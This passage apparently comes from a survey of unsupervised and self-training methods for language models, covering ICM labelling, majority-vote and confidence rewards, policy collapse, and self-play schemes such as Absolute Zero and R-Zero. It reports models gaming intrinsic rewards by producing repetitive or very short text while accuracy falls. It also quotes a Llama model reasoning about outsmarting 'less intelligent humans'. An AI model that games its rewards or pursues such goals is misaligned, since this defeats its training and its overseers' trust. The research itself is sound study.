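Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models trained on other labels on four tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether a claim about a common misconception is true, and in Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote.

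| Task | Labels from ICM | Human-provided labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The human-provided labels are single opinions from crowd workers for Alpaca and the benchmarks' correct labels for the other tasks. ICM almost matched the correct labels and beat the crowd workers. The Alpaca test counted the majority view of four people as correct, and coherent labels from a model predicted that majority better than one person's noisy labels did. This doesn't mean that the model understands helpfulness better than people do.

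Wen and colleagues chose the gender task because models are already far better at it than people, so human labels would limit their accuracy. Five people they hired got only about 60% right, compared with 80% for the model.

Without any examples, the same base models had scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks, which is close to chance. The researchers thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the search on a copy of the data with the correct labels deleted. A colleague also reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

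ICM's labels worked considerably better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. For the comparison, the team took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The result suggests that ICM doesn't work simply because these models tolerate any roughly accurate set of labels. ICM's mistakes presumably follow from the concept the model is using, so they harm its training less than random ones do.

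The team then built a chatbot from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the chatbot against it for 250,000 attempts at mathematics, coding and other instructions. They trained a second chatbot in the same way, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two chatbots scored about the same on average, but the one trained with ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

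This is the strongest result so far for replacing human comparisons in a commercial model, but the scores came from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus. On a public test of reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM when both had 5,000 pairs. Its advantage was clearest on difficult chat and mathematics comparisons, where it was right 66% of the time and most of the others were close to chance. With only 512 human labels, it did worse than ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs. Human labels therefore still help when they are careful and plentiful, at least for Claude 4 Sonnet.

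### Preferences that no model can guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They made pairs of poems, with exactly one poem in each pair mentioning the sun, and labeled that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A better search method would not help. One reader may prefer poems with the sun and another poems without it. If both use the same model, poems and instruction, the method produces the same labels for both. Labels that match the first reader's preferences 70% of the time match the second's 30% of the time, and the average accuracy across the two readers is 50% whatever the labels are. The method therefore needs information from outside the model about which reader's preferences to follow.

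A model can need very little information about what a reader prefers. One sentence saying that the reader likes the sun would be enough, and a constitution can provide this kind of information. Wen and colleagues propose combining constitutions with ICM, so that people write the principles and ICM is used to identify which answers follow them. People would still have to check that the model interprets each principle as its writers meant it.

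### When the most coherent labels are the wrong ones

The poems are an extreme case because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem related to the sun. A more worrying possibility is that the labels are perfectly consistent with one another but track a concept that nobody asked for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with several methods that use no labels for the task. Instead of ICM, they used a similar method that needs much less compute. It labels examples over several rounds and includes each round's labels in the next round's prompts. An earlier comparison had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

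In one test, the prompt asked the model to sort political statements by factual correctness, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. They also tended to pick out toxic comments when asked about a different feature of the comments. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

The team also varied the proportion of examples with each label. Standard test sets contain about as many right answers as wrong ones, but a company looking for malicious commands in its logs might have 99 safe commands for every malicious one, or no malicious ones at all. This is a problem for ICM because its rules are meant to prevent it from giving every example the same label, which is the correct labelling for a log without attacks.

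A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. None of them did reliably well on any of the three tests. Combining several predictors, or adding correct labels from an easier task, only partly helped.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why such methods work when they do. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the model gives to the whole set, which is the sum of each answer's log probability given the earlier answers. ICM uses a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others.

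In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally between mustard and something else on burgers, and between ketchup and something else on fries, with the two choices independent. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular (35%) than mayonnaise (30%), but only 17.5% of people choose both, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set of answers. Considering questions together can therefore lead to different answers from considering them separately.

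On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining. A labelling is coherent if the model can describe it briefly, and what counts as brief depends on the text the model has read. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favour brief descriptions, one that uses the best available approximation to the real data gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case. They treat a pretrained model as that approximation. They add that a higher guarantee doesn't make a method better in practice, and they didn't compare theirs with the alternatives.

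One objection is that conspiracy theories are coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining covers enough text for a model to assign most such theories a low probability. That is a fair answer for claims that contradict nearly everything else in the training text, but not for Canavan and colleagues' political statements, because sorting them by party is also a simple rule that the model has learned well.

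Another risk is that a model can lose part of its gain if it keeps optimising coherence, as happened in Qiu and colleagues' own small experiment. They had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly rewrite its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers.

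### How close a model's own verdicts come to correct labels

Qi and colleagues measured how much performance a closed loop loses without correct labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement about him would be false. So Bob is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding characters makes it harder.

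The model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of one solution it had mostly accepted and one it had mostly rejected. The variant with revision instead paired a rejected solution with the model's correction of it. The test used puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | Accuracy |
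|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts with revision | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 44.8% |
| Correct labels, one stage | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts on easy puzzles, then correct labels on harder ones | 53.3% |
| Correct labels on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report that training on the model's own verdicts scores 8 to 13 points lower than training on correct labels. The upper figure compares one round of self-training with two stages of training on correct labels. With equal numbers of stages, the gap is about 6 points for one stage and 8.5 for two. The comparison still slightly favors self-training, because its 44.8% score was the best result from four voting thresholds.

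The two bottom rows matter more to anyone paying for labels, because they show that correct labels for the easy puzzles added nothing once the model had correct labels for the harder ones. In this experiment, people could have let the model label the easy puzzles and labeled only the harder ones themselves.

Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model started at 7.8% and never got above 8.4% with its own verdicts, while correct labels took it to 12.5%. It often spoiled correct solutions when it revised them. The 12-billion-parameter model went from 47.5% to 52.8% with revision and to 53.6% with correct labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But this comparison covers only one stage of training, and for the 4-billion-parameter model, a second stage with correct labels added almost 7 points more.

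The gains were much smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 questions with its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on another, but didn't improve on a third. Qi and colleagues suspect the model can't tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, but they can't rule out that the training questions differed too much from the tests.

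Stricter judging may help. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) took questions from the same source and had Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, write eight solutions to each. The model then checked every solution in three ways. First, it predicted the question from the solution and compared its prediction with the real question. Second, it looked for errors of fact or logic. Third, it judged whether the answer was correct. It ran each check five times, and a single "no" was enough to reject a solution.

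Suppose a judge accepts correct solutions 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. If five verdicts were independent, 59% of correct solutions would pass all five, but only 3% of wrong ones would. Verdicts from one model aren't independent, because it may misread the same step every time, so requiring five passes filters out fewer wrong solutions than this calculation suggests.

Fine-tuning on the solutions that passed raised the model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 69.3%, about three more problems out of 30. The average gain across this and another mathematics competition was 8.4 points. With a filter that also used five judgments per solution, but only of whether it was correct, the gain was 4.9 points. Lee and Liang used correct answers on separate tests to decide which saved version of the model to keep, but not to choose the training solutions.

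In Lee and Liang's experiment on programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while training on filtered ones improved it. This seems to conflict with the Apple study, in which unfiltered solutions helped. Apple's researchers had altered the sampling settings, while Lee and Liang used fairly ordinary ones. That may explain the difference, but neither experiment varied both the sampling and the filter.

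## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Lee and Liang's filter needs up to 15 extra verdicts from the model for every solution. Rewards based on the solutions themselves take less computation. If a model attempts a problem 64 times and answers 113 in 40 of those attempts, a program can treat 113 as the correct answer and train the model towards it. The program can also use the probability the model gave each token to reward confident text. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic because they come only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. They require no reference answers or judge, so they meet Qi and colleagues' closed-loop condition. Rewarding agreement has raised accuracy almost as much as using correct answers in short training runs, but accuracy has usually collapsed in long runs on many problems.

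### Majority vote as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. For each question the model writes 64 solutions, and a program takes the most common final answer as a pseudo-label, an answer that the model itself produced and that training then treats as correct. The reward is

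r = 1 if the solution ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the solutions. The vote is repeated during training, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model improves.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
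| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These scores are for the same questions the models trained on, but the 7-billion-parameter model also improved on tests it had not trained on. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as much as it did when the reward was based on correct answers.

How well the method works depends on what the model can already do. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest. A Mistral model that started at 0.8% on AIME fell to zero.

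At the start of training on AIME, the model's most common answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were the same as they would have been with correct labels. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong label and rightly earned nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it a main reason why training works on hard questions.

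The 92% is only limited reassurance, because training can favor a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose two of ten solutions share a wrong answer and the other eight all differ, with one of them right. The shared answer wins the vote, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct because the other seven wrong solutions get zero. GRPO then gives the two solutions with the shared answer an advantage of +2 each and every other solution −0.5, including the right one, so training makes only the shared wrong answer more likely.

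### Rewards for confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Confidence can be computed for any text. INTUITOR, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a measure called self-certainty:

r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, π_t is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, and U gives every token the same probability. The reward is high when the model is far from guessing at random. Other methods from 2025 reward low entropy, which is a standard measure of uncertainty:

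r = −(1/T) Σ H(π_t), where H(π_t) = −Σ π_t(v) log π_t(v)

The sum in H runs over all tokens v that could come next. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split gives a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.51 and 0.33, and a 99–1 split gives 1.61 and 0.06. Entropy can't fall below zero, while self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely token's probability shrinks.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two small models in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

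| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.2 | 25.1 |
| Correct answers | 38.3 | 30.1 |
| Majority vote | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Low entropy | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Self-certainty | 34.8 | 27.0 |

Majority voting came within a point of training on correct answers. The two confidence rewards achieved less than half of that gain.

### What voting does to the probabilities

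He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a single problem. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. The exact solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Here r is 1 for the majority solutions and 0 for the rest, so the first group's probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) and the second group's by 1. After rescaling, the majority's share is

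p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.60, the numerator is 0.60 × 2.72 = 1.63 and the denominator is 1.63 + 0.40 = 2.03, so the best possible result of one round is p′ = 0.80. If each later round starts from the previous optimum, the next two optima are 0.92 and 0.97.

The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. If it is right, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and then 92%. If it is wrong and all the other solutions are right, the same shift lowers accuracy from 40% to 20% and then 8%. This is called sharpening because probability moves toward answers the model already favoured.

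He et al. prove that repeated rounds of sharpening make p, the probability of the majority answer, converge to 1 if the majority answer stays the same in every round and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. In the limit, the model gives only solutions that end in the first round's majority answer, in the same proportions to one another as before training. If each round reaches its optimum, the remaining probability, 1 − p, is multiplied each round by a factor that approaches e^(−1/β), about 0.37 for β = 1. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so convergence is slower.

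The theorem as stated requires only that p rise in every round. This doesn't ensure that p approaches 1, because it could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below 1. The proof uses the stronger condition given here and covers only majority voting. A similar argument is sketched for most confidence rewards, but self-certainty needs a separate one.

The assumptions held when the team trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 votes per round. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the votes, stayed the most common throughout, and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 updates.

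A model's majority answers can't all stay fixed when it trains on many problems at once. If they did, voting would be no more accurate after training than before, and single answers could at best match it. But in the TTRL experiments, voting became more accurate. On AMC, a school mathematics competition, a vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (He and colleagues label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained model's scores are those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Training on some questions must therefore have changed the model's most common answers to others.

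### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each. At first, majority voting matched and sometimes beat training on correct answers on three competition tests. Later, the model's solutions agreed with each other more and more, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern called policy collapse.

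The team tried to prevent collapse by changing the training settings. A KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Making 64 small updates from each batch of votes caused collapse within 20 steps, because most of those updates used votes from an outdated model. Collecting more votes also made training less stable. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with 8. More votes identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, which speeds up sharpening. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at about step 1,000, after roughly four passes.

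The five rewards failed in different ways. In the table, π_t(y_t) is the probability the model gave to the token it actually wrote.

| Reward | Formula | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, 0 otherwise | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Slow decline |
| Low entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | Repetitive text |
| Average log probability | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | Repetitive text |
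| Probability of the whole answer | Π π_t(y_t) | Very short answers |

Scoring an answer by multiplying its token probabilities favours short answers. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its score by repeating a sentence it can easily predict.

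He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards and that engineering can only postpone it. Their evidence is strong for base models. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had nearly collapsed by step 200. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions still received the right reward more than 80% of the time at the end of its run. The claim that models like this one will also eventually collapse is an extrapolation.

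The team recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which happens when nearly every solution to a problem ends in the same wrong answer. They call it the Model Collapse Step, although "model collapse" usually refers to damage over successive models. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, so a developer could use the step to choose a base model. Measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that such training would have needed, and required no correct answers.

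### Training on a few problems

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems separately, 100 times each, using the average log probability as the reward instead of the vote. On 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually right, even though the model's most probable answer was initially wrong.

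They also trained the model on six problems, again separately, where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right answers on two problems outside the training set. The same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so the model was probably already close to solving them, which makes this weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems.

Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The team used majority voting to train on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same result for 32 and 512 problems. The KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few problems memorises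 their answers without changing much elsewhere.

This helps explain TTRL's success. AIME has only 30 questions, and when He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of a single AMC test, accuracy rose and then held steady. The limit probably differs between models, since Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 questions of MATH-500 ten times without a collapse.

One experiment trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the first steps, the majority answer was correct for only one or two problems, and after step 100 it was correct for none. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from finishing solutions more reliably or stating answers in the expected form. Some models also improve when their rewards are random. An early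 gain is therefore poor evidence that the majority vote gave the model useful information.

### Why more problems make collapse more likely

The convergence theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 32 problems are safe and 512 are not. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the difference to the parameters that problems share. For example, a parameter that makes the model more inclined to answer "0" affects its answers to every problem and receives a training signal from all of them.

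Ding's simplified model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log odds of answering + to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i belongs to one problem, v is common to all, and λ sets how strongly v affects the answers. With three votes per problem, training on a problem pushes its log odds by an average amount proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push favours whichever answer is ahead. It is zero at p = 0.5, and it fades again as the model becomes certain.

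Suppose half the problems have p = 0.60 and the other half p = 0.40, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance in the sampling then moves them all slightly towards +, to 0.65 and 0.45, the first half pushes v up with a strength of 0.068 and the second half pushes it down with a strength of only 0.025, so the shift grows. When the model is surer of its answers, with the favoured answer's probability above about 79%, the same kind of shift weakens the first half's push and strengthens the second's, so the shift shrinks.

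Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Training averages over all problems, so each u_i receives only 1/N of the signal, while v collects all of it. With twice as many problems, each takes twice as long to become confident, which gives the common shift twice as long to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

Here δ is the size of the accidental shift at the start, F₀ is the initial push on a problem and F* = 0.096 is the largest possible push. In simulations the numerator was about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and favoured answers starting at 62%, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Above this threshold, the simulated model gave the same answer to every problem, and its reward rose almost to 1 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Halving λ would make the threshold about four times as high. The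 threshold is close to the 512 problems in the language-model experiment only by coincidence, because Ding chose the value of λ.

Ding also tested the idea on a small transformer that read six digits and judged whether the first three added up to more than the last three. One version of the network ran on each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the results, so any shift common to all inputs cancelled out. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding restored a strong parameter that moves all answers together, the network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that collapse in this network requires such a parameter.

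The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Its predictions from measurements taken before training were right in 71% of cases, slightly below the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. It predicted almost no growth of the common shift for one ordinary network, but that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The influence of parameters changes during training, and a network has many shared tendencies besides a preference for one answer.

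Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and one of the theory's predictions fits badly with He et al.'s results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In Ding's simplified model, taking more votes per problem raises the critical number, which should make collapse less likely. But He et al. found that Qwen collapsed sooner with more votes. They measured when it collapsed, not how many problems it could tolerate, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the theory doesn't explain the faster collapse.

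### Having the model check instead of vote

He and colleagues think this problem can be avoided in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 4 and 3 can make 97 as 25 × 4 − 3. The model wrote an expression, then reread it with a list of the rules and answered true or false.

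After training on 4,000 puzzles, base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were much more accurate when the reward was this self-verification rather than the average log probability, and they did not collapse. The accuracy of the smaller model's instruction-tuned version rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Training worked for this version with either of two checking prompts, but for the base model with only one.

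It is unclear how much the true score contributed to the reward. In one place He and colleagues write that they used the true scoring function "for reward score computation", but elsewhere they describe the model's own verdict as the reward used during training. The second description fits their measurements better. They tracked how often the training reward matched the true one, and the match rate dropped around step 200 before settling above 50%. If the true score had been the reward, the rate would have been 100% throughout. They most likely used the true score only to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

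In that case the experiment provides little evidence about their broader argument for outside verifiers, which is that a compiler or proof checker stays just as reliable as the model improves. The checker here was the model in training. They also compared it only with training on the true score and with a reward that fails quickly, not with majority voting.

### Proposed remedies

A majority vote can be wrong because of sampling chance or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4. The less likely answer wins about 29% of the time with 8 votes, counting half the ties as wins, and about 5% of the time with 64. But if the more likely answer is wrong, adding votes only makes the wrong label more consistent.

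*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Its method therefore deals with the first kind, by updating the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is unreliable. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

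Other remedies change what counts as agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it passes a strict threshold, and also marks some answers as probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes basing rewards on the whole distribution of answers, because a vote discards every answer except the winner, and a minority answer may be right.

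Huang and colleagues tested a method called FREIA against the other intrinsic rewards. It favours the majority answer when the model's answers agree and rare answers when they are scattered. FREIA averaged 38.5% on the first of their two models, against 38.1% for plain voting, and 30.1% on the second, against 29.5%. The second difference is so small that one extra correct answer on each of two AIME tests would account for it.

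Ding tried to stop the collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In the small transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus and none of 24 did with a large enough one, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network gave both answers but chose between them by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. The bonus would also be a mistake wherever the correct answers are not evenly balanced.

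None of these methods can detect when a confident majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check the solutions, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. This makes the labels more reliable, but the training signal no longer comes from the model alone.

A second language model can also supply the outside information. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded small models for answers that a separate model assigned a high probability. This works for open-ended requests, which have no final answer to vote on. AI judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

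Part of that gain did not come from the second model's knowledge. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the second model with a network with random weights, the trained model still won 55.8% of comparisons. It won 63.0% when a copy of the original model provided the reward and 70.0% with the best outside model. The method resembles distillation, since it trains one model towards text to which another assigns high probability. Gorbett and Shirazi did not test long training runs, in which the model could drift towards whatever style the second model predicts most easily.

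## Models that write their own practice problems

Training on majority votes or confidence scores removes the need for reference answers but still requires questions, which people wrote in those experiments. A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful as a model improves. In proposer–solver training, a model writes its own questions. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a question, and another copy, the solver, attempts it several times. The solver's reward depends on whether its answers are right, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Researchers call this self-play, although the two copies do different jobs, unlike the two sides in AlphaZero's games.

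### Why middling difficulty teaches most

GRPO can learn from a problem only if the solver's attempts include both successes and failures. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the chance that 8 attempts include both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for p = 0.5, 90% for p = 0.25 and 57% for p = 0.1. Problems of medium difficulty therefore waste the fewest attempts, but a wide range of difficulties is useful.

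Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, argue for aiming at exactly 50%. They measure how much a solver can still learn by the KL divergence between it and the best possible policy. They cite a result that this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is highest at p = 0.5. But for a reward of 1 or 0, the exact solution for RLHF gives a divergence of

log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With β = 0.1, it is 4.3, far below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At that β, the divergence is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 10% of the time. The theory therefore doesn't show that a 50% success rate is best, and the best difficulty has to be found by experiment.

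### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and solve problems based on short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the input 5 and the output 13. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the 5, and predicts the 13.
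- In abduction, it sees the program and the 13, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some examples, such as 1 → 5 and 2 → 7, and writes the program. Python tests that program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

For the first two kinds, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the reference answer is right even if the model would have got it wrong. A filter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

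If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is zero when s is 0. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

The table compares models that started from the same two versions of Qwen2.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on human-curated mathematics problems and AceCoder on curated coding problems.

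| Model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| with AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best model trained on curated problems, but the two were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, training on curated problems gave the higher score, also by 1.8 points. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model averaged 46.7, about the same as the base model after training on self-written problems.

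The gains in mathematics are striking because the model practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues compare these gains, of 10.9 and 15.2 points, with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on curated coding problems. This comparison exaggerates the difference because most of those models started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve.

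Training the proposer mattered little. When the researchers trained only the solver, the average score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems and asking it for different ones, which suggests that variety in the problems mattered more than training the proposer to judge their difficulty. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

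A version built on Llama 3.1 8B produced what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment" when its reasoning on one problem included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages of this kind but didn't report how often these occurred or whether the untrained model produced them too, so the passages don't show that self-play gave the model a hostile goal. A reward for correct outputs does leave the content of the reasoning unsupervised, as the passages show, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training still needs oversight.

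### R-Zero

Python can't check most mathematics questions written in ordinary language. R-Zero uses majority voting instead. The solver answers each question ten times, and the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Here p is the share of answers that match the most common one. Leaving out the penalty, the two proposers' rewards compare as follows:

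| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, "success" means that an attempt matches the solver's most common answer, because R-Zero measures agreement and not correctness. The rate can't be 0%, since the most common answer always matches itself. If the solver never finds the right answer but makes the same mistake in half its attempts, the proposer still gets the full reward.

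In each round, the updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. A program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them, using the majority answers as pseudo-labels. Huang and colleagues then had stronger models estimate how many of these labels were right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
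|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The same was true of the 8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round, then to 53.8 and 54.7, according to the *R-Zero* project page. Even so, the result is good for a method that isn't given correct answers. Training the smaller model on human-labelled problems brought it to 50.6, only slightly above its best score with R-Zero.

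The labels got worse partly because the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. The reward also steers the proposer towards questions that split the vote, where the majority answer is least reliable. Some of these questions are ambiguous rather than hard.

Bad labels probably don't fully explain the decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Using a single model for both roles gave worse results. Performance peaked after one round, when only 63% of the labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python supplies the answers.

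### Problems from documents and from topic names

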